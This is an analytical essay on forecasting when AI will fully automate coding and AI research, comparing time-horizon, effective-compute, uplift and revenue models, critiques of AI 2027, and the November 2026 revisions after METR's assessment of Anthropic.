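If the doubling time is constant, Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold corresponds to a 62-month range of dates. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, that range shrinks to 13 months. Lifland's and Jurkovic's median thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on this curve AI would reach them less than eight months apart. Infinitely many of these doublings would take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total, so AI would pass every finite threshold by early 2029.

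Switching from the constant curve to the accelerating one brings the date for the ten-year threshold forward by 36 months. Keeping the constant curve but lowering the threshold to one month brings the date forward by 31 months. Lifland's uncertainty about the doubling time produces a wider range of dates than his uncertainty about the threshold. His interval for the doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the ten-year threshold between 41 and 147 months away on the constant curve.

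The full simulation gave a median of August 2027, 28 months after the forecast appeared. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released. More importantly, it assumes that AI speeds up research on the way to the threshold, so even the "exponential" runs accelerate in calendar time. Lifland's median estimate was that algorithms would improve 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed.

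### Counting the obstacles separately

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a second method, to which Lifland gave more weight. They first estimated when AI would match the best person given eight hours on each problem in RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. They then estimated how long AI would need to progress from there to handling longer tasks, larger bodies of code, work without automatic feedback, several connected projects, and the specialised work of an AI company, all fast enough and at a low enough cost.

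In this second method, AI initially needs a horizon of only two to four weeks on tasks with clear feedback, timed by how long top experts take. Lifland's ten years in the first method therefore had to cover task length as well as missing feedback, unfamiliar code and other differences between tests and real jobs, which the second method measures in months.

Outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the second method and got a median of January 2032, compared with December 2028 for Lifland and October 2027 for Jurkovic. Most of their disagreement with Lifland was about things that the time horizon doesn't measure. They expected AI to reach the required task length sooner than he did, after 12.7 months of progress at the 2024 rate instead of 18. But they allowed 18.3 months for learning to work without feedback (he allowed 6), 11 months for large bodies of code (he allowed 3),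 and 14.7 months for obstacles nobody had listed (he allowed 5.5).

Adjusting for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, moved all three forecasts later. The final medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* sets out the objections with the forecasters' replies. The most important objection is that, on the accelerating curve, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite, τ/(1 − d), doesn't depend on the present horizon.

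Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, for example, adds almost 36 doublings. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would take over 19 years instead of six to reach the ten-year threshold. On the accelerating curve, it would take 45 months instead of 37.

The forecasters replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. On their curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double it. This makes the curve coherent, but the forecast still depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured. If d is 0.95 instead of 0.9, AI reaches the ten-year threshold after 51 months instead of 37. The April forecast used a single value of d for all its accelerating runs, and Lifland added uncertainty about it in May.

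One of his two arguments for d being below 1, which Kokotajlo also makes, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Even so, the trend might not accelerate until the horizon had passed ten years. The forecasters think it possible but unlikely that growth will stay close to exponential until near the end. One reader, an AI safety researcher, objected that AI probably needs at least one more breakthrough before superintelligence is possible. The wait for that breakthrough would widen the forecast and lower the probability of the earliest dates.

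Lifland's second argument is that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and correction of mistakes. A single improvement should therefore help with all of these very long tasks. He estimated how hard various doublings would be, then calculated the d they implied. Comparing hours-long tasks with weeks-long ones gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, but it suggests that a single constant d is too simple, since most of the acceleration he expects comes at lengths that no AI had reached.

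titotal also showed that many different curves fit METR's past data, and the forecasters agreed. Later results haven't settled the matter. In November 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If their 80% horizon is a quarter of that, as it was for Claude Sonnet 3.7, it grew from 15 minutes to about ten hours in the 19 months after April 2025. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives ten hours, and the accelerating curve from the table gives about nine. METR's measurements are too imprecise to tell these apart, but the constant curve reaches ten years of work in early 2030 and the accelerating one in the spring of 2028.

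### The coding error and the corrections

titotal found a coding error by running the model backwards. For the years before 2025 it implied that AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI. The program had to fill in the research speed-up between 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Lifland meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, whose geometric mean is 0.87, so the speed-up halfway would be 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gave 3.06. Correcting this alone moved the median nine months later.

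Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted several changes in May. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which delayed the date by 13 months. With all the corrections, the median of the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. None of the listed changes altered the required horizon. The new median was still well inside the original 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039.

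The well-known graph of rising time horizons in *AI 2027* had a separate problem. The forecasters had drawn it with a simplified curve rather than from the simulation, and a coding error gave that curve the wrong shape. They apologised, but said the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was. The graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than their model did, so new AI systems that matched the graph were ahead of the actual forecast.

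titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, is already making an assumption about AI, and they think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of making the model. It gives little reason to trust the month the model produces, since one mistaken line of code could move the median by nine of them.

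### From task length to effective compute

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, and made the Automated Coder its main coding milestone. The new model measures the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude of effective compute, instead of months of progress at the 2024 rate. Effective compute may grow more slowly if companies can't keep increasing their computing budgets and research staff at the same rate.

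Suppose effective compute is growing tenfold a year while the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 0.375 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 6.1 orders of magnitude if every doubling requires the same amount, and 3.1 if each requires 10% less than the last. If effective compute later grew by half as many orders of magnitude a year, the remaining doublings would take twice as long.

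The required task length thus becomes a threshold on the same kind of scale Cotra used, but the model derives it from METR's trend instead of from the brain. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows, given the company's compute supply, its staff, and the coding AI has taken over. Lifland's median for d in this version is 0.92.

With his median inputs, the new model predicts the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model predicted January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. About two years of the five-year delay from January 2027 come from smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing and staff adds about a year, and so does accounting for the computation that experiments need. Revised inputs, mostly for the growth of the time horizon, add the last year.

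METR found that just one of the model's 33 parameters, d, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote that analysis, suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate d precisely.

When Kokotajlo changed only d, setting it to 1, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the forecast was 2030. The shape of the curve matters less when growth is faster, because the curves have less time to separate.

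However, he doubted that he should have kept the same required horizon when he changed the curve. A forecaster who expects constant doubling needs a different definition of the horizon, and perhaps a different threshold too. So the threshold and d aren't really independent, and a calculation like the one in the table, which changes one and holds the other fixed, is only a guide.

Better data may not arrive in time to help. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because creating long tasks and timing people on them is so expensive. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or rising towards infinity.

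### What an impressive model is evidence for

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from a median of 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

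That cut probably had a small effect on his date. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and d is 0.92. Shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date for a three-year threshold forward by about 12 months. Lowering the threshold to one year then brings the date forward by only another two and a half months, because the last doublings are quick.

Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the threshold still matters, because an impressive model may show only that AI has advanced. If Opus 4.6 impressed him because it could do longer tasks than earlier models, METR's measurements already include that progress. The update used those measurements to revise both the present level and the doubling time, so lowering the threshold as well would count the same evidence twice.

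The cut is justified if the model was more useful than he would have expected from an AI with its measured horizon. That would mean a given score on METR's tests corresponds to more usefulness in real work than he had thought, so the score required for an Automated Coder is lower. Much of the uncertainty in Lifland's threshold prior is about how test scores translate into real work, so such evidence could reasonably change the prior a lot. Naam later found that AI's horizons on companies' own tasks were far shorter than benchmarks implied, which by the same logic is a reason to raise the threshold.

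A third possibility is that METR had underestimated Opus 4.6. The estimate was so uncertain that the true level could have been more than two doublings higher. Raising the present level by one doubling shortens the distance to the threshold as much as lowering the threshold by one doubling. But so far METR can check only the present level, by using harder tasks.

The update also mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. This is evidence that programmers found it useful, but revenue also depends on price and how quickly companies adopt new tools. To revise the threshold, a forecaster needs to know how much more work people get done with an AI of a given horizon. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, if good data existed, than guess which METR horizon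 was enough.

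## Measuring research speed-up instead of task length

Kwa's forecast of February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, replaces time horizons with rough estimates of uplift, which measures AI's usefulness directly. It has eight parameters and predicts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

E is the effective compute of the best AI, H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share of tasks AI can do, f, rises. This share follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of E, the same S-shape that METR fits to its test results. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa forecasts 99% automation instead.

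Kwa doesn't need to guess the threshold separately, because it follows from the curve. AI reaches 99% when E is 99^(1/v) times H. He put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the threshold is between 3.0 and 8.4 orders of magnitude above H. This range is still wide, but it depends on how fast automation is spreading now, which researchers can in principle measure.

Kwa also assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. With the middle values of both ranges, the threshold was 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute above the AI of that month. He assumed software would become five times as efficient each year and computation would grow 2.6-fold, so effective compute would grow 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would reach the threshold in the autumn of 2031. The full model's median is later, in 2032, because both kinds of growth slow down during the simulation.

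A second equation determines how fast software efficiency, S, improves:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers and C is computation. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so once AI does half of the tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computation. They add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the total. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. Kwa put β between 0.3 and 1.

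Kwa calls these ranges educated guesses, but only β and 1/v change the date much. With β at 0.9, the median is 2034, and the median passes 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Labour's share hardly affects the date, because labour and computation both grow quickly.

Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would reach 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model implied. Another commenter removed algorithmic progress from the model and still got 99% automation by 2045. Growth in computation alone is enough to move AI up the model's curve, so much of the forecast depends on the curve's assumed shape.

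### An argument against distant thresholds

Kwa used the same curve to argue that an Automated Coder can't need a very long time horizon. The median requirement in the AI Futures Model was 125 years of human work. In a reply to Lifland, Kwa started from the group's published estimate that AI gave companies an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026, meaning it helped as much as having 1.6 times as many engineers. If people do only what AI can't, an uplift of U means AI does 1 − 1/U of the work, or 37.5% here. Kwa assumed the share was at most 20% a year earlier.

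On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds, f/(1 − f), rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The odds went from 0.25 to 0.6 in the year, so their natural logarithm rose by 0.876. At 95% automation the odds are 19, so the logarithm must rise by a further 3.46, which would take just under four more years at the same pace. Time horizons were growing about eightfold a year, so they would grow by a factor of nearly 3,700 in that time. Kwa arrived at a horizon of about 14 years, which implies a starting horizon of between seven and eight hours.

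Kwa treated 95% on his curve as roughly equivalent to full coding automation in the AI Futures Model. That model's curve levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite level, about where Kwa's curve passes 95%. METR's note calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary". With a ceiling of 101%, AI would take nearly two years longer to automate all coding at the same pace.

Lifland replied that the figure of 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8. The table changes only this figure and keeps Kwa's other assumptions.

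| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Share automated | Years to 95% at the same pace | Time horizon at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 8.2 | about 100,000 years |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 3.9 | 14 years |
| 1.8 | 44% | 2.7 | 1.1 years |

Kwa considered anything from 1.4 to 2.5 plausible, and at 1.4 his argument no longer rules out a 125-year threshold. If automation at the start of 2025 was well below 20%, the slope was steeper and the threshold is lower. By this argument, a sharp rise in uplift would be strong evidence against distant thresholds, but applying it would take better data than Kwa had. He concluded only that the crossing should come before about 2045.

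### Extrapolating the uplift itself

Kwa's curve also explains why forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), then uplift minus one is f/(1 − f), which equals (E/H)^v and so grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, Kwa's range for 1/v implies that uplift minus one doubles about every 5 to 14 months.

In the AI Futures Project's three-number model of August 2026, Kokotajlo's extrapolation from an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 20 puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full AI Futures Model puts the threshold at 32 in the median case. The AI Futures Project chose the lower threshold of 20 because the full model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the predicted crossing by only three and a half months, and raising it to 100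 delays it by a year.

The shape of the trend also matters less than it does for time horizons, because so few doublings remain. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches an uplift of 20 after 18 months instead of 21, and if each takes 10% longer, it takes 25 months. For Lifland's ten-year time horizon, the same two assumptions gave 37 and 168 months. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, suggested that uplift will grow more slowly than it has so far if judgement and alignment limit how useful AI is and companies can't improve them as fast as narrow technical skill.

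The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

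If employees overstate the gain by the same factor every time, the doubling time is still right. But the two surveys differed, since the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean for technical staff. In another survey, Anthropic's employees reported a productivity gain of 50%. Starting from 1.5 instead of 1.25 would remove one doubling and lengthen the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to nearly five.

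A reader of the August post questioned the threshold because speeding up programmers isn't the same as replacing them. One of the forecasters answered that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift indicates how close AI is to that point. The reader thought the best programmers might get far past an uplift of 32 before any manager could do without them, or that AI might replace programmers well before uplift reached 32.

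This weakens the claim that the threshold is better known. By Kwa's formula, an uplift of 20 means AI does 95% of the work, and a company that dismissed its engineers would have nobody to do the other 5%. An Automated Coder has to be worth more without the engineers than the engineers are without AI, but uplift measures only what the two achieve together. The figure of 20 comes from a model of how automation will proceed, which the forecasters adjusted.

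### How much AI helps now

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025. Fifty-seven experienced developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had been in an earlier METR study and by 4% for the other 47, which correspond to speed-up factors of 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no effect. In the earlier study, which used AI from early 2025, AI had increased the time taken by 19%.

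METR considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown a large uplift. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speed-up of 20%. Neither METR's results nor this estimate measures uplift inside an AI company.

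The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. Staff compared their productivity to what it would be with no AI at all, and their answers varied widely. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In METR's first study, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity. A serial uplift of 4 means AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. A parallel uplift of 4 means AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which helps much less because people can't divide all work between them. In the AI Futures Model, the serial uplift is the square root of the parallel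 one, so the parallel uplift of 1.8 that Lifland gave is a serial uplift of only 1.34. Employees may also have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, which counts tasks they do only because AI makes them quick.

Greenblatt guessed that the serial uplift was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering. If he came to believe it was 4, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would drop from four years away to 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already closer to the threshold, and little from expecting faster progress.

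Another estimate starts from how much code people write. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Kwa (2026) asked what this implied for a researcher's whole output, using a standard economic formula:

uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. This β is unrelated to the one in Kwa's February model. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is 2.8. The uplift hardly changes if coding and other research work are moderately good or moderately poor substitutes. Allowing for AI to help most with unimportant code lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

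Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush thought Kwa was relying too much on one number. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and about half of the remaining code is of very little value, useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold. The formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess. These uplift figures are for a researcher's whole job. In the same calculation, coding alone becomes eight times as fast, so a forecaster has to know which uplift the threshold refers to.

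AI progress speeds up by less than the workforce does, because experiments and training also need compute. Greenblatt assumes that research speed is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is the serial uplift, and that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs. An uplift of 4 then makes research 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported in a survey. Greenblatt found this hard to believe if the survey measured anything like serial uplift.

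### Whether uplift narrows the forecast

Kwa claimed that even rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower ranges than time horizons do. Lifland doubted this because forecasters had so little evidence about present uplift or its trend. He thought it more plausible that uplift would do as well as time horizons or slightly better. Both agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026, and Kwa accepted that forecasters needed better data.

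We can use the estimates of present uplift to test his claim. The table shows when Kokotajlo's three-number model would reach an uplift of 20 if each estimate were correct for August 2026.

| Estimate of present uplift | Value | Doublings to 20 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, new participants | 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| METR, returning participants | 1.2 | 6.6 | spring 2029 |
| Redwood Research, research engineering | 1.75 | 4.7 | July 2028 |
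| Kokotajlo | 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic, staff survey | 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The dates span 31 months, about nine times the shift from raising the threshold from 20 to 32. METR's figures are probably too low for August, because its developers used older AI and held back the tasks that suited AI best. Even so, these estimates cover about six doublings. If a forecaster also let the threshold range from 10 to 100 and treated the two errors as independent, the total would be about seven doublings. Lifland's interval for the time horizon covered 14 doublings. Using uplift instead therefore narrows the range, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the present level of uplift, which researchers can study.

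Another commenter on Kwa's model objected to treating a narrow range as an advantage. The commenter argued that if reality is highly uncertain, a good model should reflect that. A precise model tends to make people overconfident, and its uncertainty may just be hidden in assumptions that readers don't notice. Kwa answered that data on uplift would let forecasters bypass the poorly understood link between time horizons and automation. He admitted that his range for uplift was an educated guess, but said the same was true of the 125-year threshold and the assumption that each doubling would be 10% faster than the last. He thought forecasters shouldn't artificially widen a model's range to match their overall uncertainty, which probably reflects things the model leaves out.

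The commenter's worry does apply to the shape of Kwa's curve. The AI Futures Model has an explicit parameter, d, for whether progress gets easier, so anyone can see how far it moves the date. Kwa's model assumes a logistic curve and includes no alternative. He identified the curve's shape as the main remaining uncertainty, because the later stages of automation may be harder than the early ones, and measurements of present uplift can't settle whether they are.

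### Revenue as a third yardstick

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and it reflects what customers will pay for real work. The forecasters fitted an exponential curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. Because the forecasters expected growth to slow soon, they assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

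The required revenue is much less clear than the required uplift. A natural comparison, which the group suggested earlier in the year, is the combined income of all software engineers. But a company could earn that much without an Automated Coder by selling useful tools to people who still had their jobs, or could build one and earn less because competition kept its prices low. Revenue also rises when a company uses more of its computation to serve customers. Readers of the August post added that pilot projects and deals financed by suppliers can raise revenue without any gain in capability.

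Lifland and colleagues combined forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons. The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence in the forecast, which the group would revise again in November. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because they share some inputs. The revenue method uses the capability index, and the forecasters used Anthropic's version of the same index to correct the doubling time of uplift. The same people also chose the uncertain numbers in all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

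## November 2026: forecasts revised after METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and five days later the AI Futures Project brought forward the dates it had forecast in August. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. METR had estimated how fast AI was improving, and the forecasters used models to work out the rest, without any new direct evidence of where the threshold lay.

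### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

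Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

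The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, it was only 1.4-fold. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. But the pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration still fits well, with the slope after the jump 1.63 times the earlier one.

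METR's judgement rests on more than this index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's estimate of a twofold speedup on trust. Anthropic's own figures support the estimate. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report.

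### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice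 as fast until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later, in which case its progress may continue at the new speed without accelerating further.

METR had interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist lacked, but outsiders can't check whether they answer this objection.

The AI Futures Project estimated AI's contribution alone as a 1.7-fold acceleration. Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives nearly the same figure, 1.72. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the acceleration, and for the case in which AI is responsible for only half of it.

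| Overall acceleration | Where the figure comes from | AI's contribution at 80% | AI's contribution at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.63 | dprkay's fit with a jump | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of about 5.3. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, arrived at a higher figure. She reckoned that software would have to improve two to three times as fast and that, if labour and computation matter equally in research, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up in labour is perhaps tenfold.

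In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but the agreement is weak support. Cotra's estimate assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the point in dispute, and METR called the polls very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

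Cotra's figure is also hard to fit into the AI Futures Model. It is a serial uplift of ten, which the model would convert to a parallel uplift of 100. In the model's median case, an Automated Coder arrives at a parallel uplift of only 32. If Anthropic doesn't yet have an Automated Coder, then the serial uplift is lower than ten, the threshold is higher than 32, or the conversion is wrong.

### Keeping the simulations that match

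The AI Futures Model produces a forecast by simulating many futures, each with its own random draw of the uncertain inputs. In November the forecasters left the model and its input distributions alone, and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and it is a way of applying Bayes' rule:

P(inputs | match) = P(match | inputs) × P(inputs) / P(match)

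Once the inputs are fixed, a simulation either matches the observation or doesn't, so P(match | inputs) is 1 or 0. Discarding the simulations that don't match leaves a sample from the posterior distribution, and the remaining futures keep the same odds relative to each other.

A measurement of current research speed can change a forecaster's estimate of an unknown threshold. In simulations where full coding automation requires relatively little effective compute, AI has already taken over more of the work by 2026 and research runs faster. These simulations are more likely to pass the filter, which shifts the threshold prior downwards. The size of the shift depends on the model's assumed link between automation and research speed.

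Among the surviving simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after the forecast appeared. The dates were later when the forecasters also used their estimate of 1.2 for AI's contribution in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the gain above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months, and simulations chosen only for matching November were typically growing faster than that.

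### What the surviving simulations can tell us

The observation was unlikely under the model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the highest probability in the group, the chance of AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 was less than 4%.

Those few simulations show what happens next if the model is right and the world is one of its rare fast cases. But the model may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in her model, which gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and thought the chance was 30% if the model was wrong. Multiplying 80% by 4% gives 3.2%, and multiplying 20% by 30% gives 6%. The first is about 35% of their sum, so after the observation she should be only about 35% confident in the model. The surviving simulations don't help her forecast what happens if the model is wrong, which now has a probability of about 65%.

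The simulations that remain after the filter may be a poor guide even to the fast cases. Forecasters usually choose input distributions to express what they think is likely, and give less thought to the extremes. A simulation gets into the fastest 4% by combining several unusual inputs. Whether those inputs make sense together has little effect on the original median, but the filtered forecast is based entirely on such combinations.

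METR's estimate could also be wrong, and the filter doesn't account for that. Suppose the forecaster's model had a median speed-up of 1.25, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The model also gave a 4% chance of a speed-up above 1.7. She treats METR's figure as a measurement of 1.7 with an 80% interval proportionally as wide as the range from 1.3 to 3. If both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by its precision gives a new median of only 1.34, so a forecaster who trusted her model would mostly conclude that the measurement was too high.

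The AI Futures Project instead trusted METR's measurement over its own model. That is reasonable if METR's evidence was much better than the model's assumptions, but the February median comes from the same assumptions, so it is hard to take at face value. The forecasters say plainly that the model was wrong. They examined its inputs and structure to find out why, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They use the filtered model mainly to see how further automation would change the pace and to learn which settings are plausible for a simpler forecast.

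### Extrapolations without the filter

The simpler forecasts gave later dates, though most were still in 2027.

| What the forecasters extended | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, rising in a straight line at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
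| Labour uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The dates in the second row depend on whether they accept the staff's reports of past uplift or assume there was no meaningful automation a year earlier. Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software also pointed to 2027, assuming the improvement can keep accelerating without more computation.

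None of the four rows depends on the rare simulations, so the forecast of 2027 doesn't rest on the filter alone. But all four rely heavily on information from Anthropic, and would all be wrong if its recent progress turned out to be unusual or its staff were exaggerating. The forecasters accept that the self-reports may be too optimistic. However, the uplift forecast leaves out the further acceleration that automation would bring, and they think an exponential curve may also be too cautious for other reasons.

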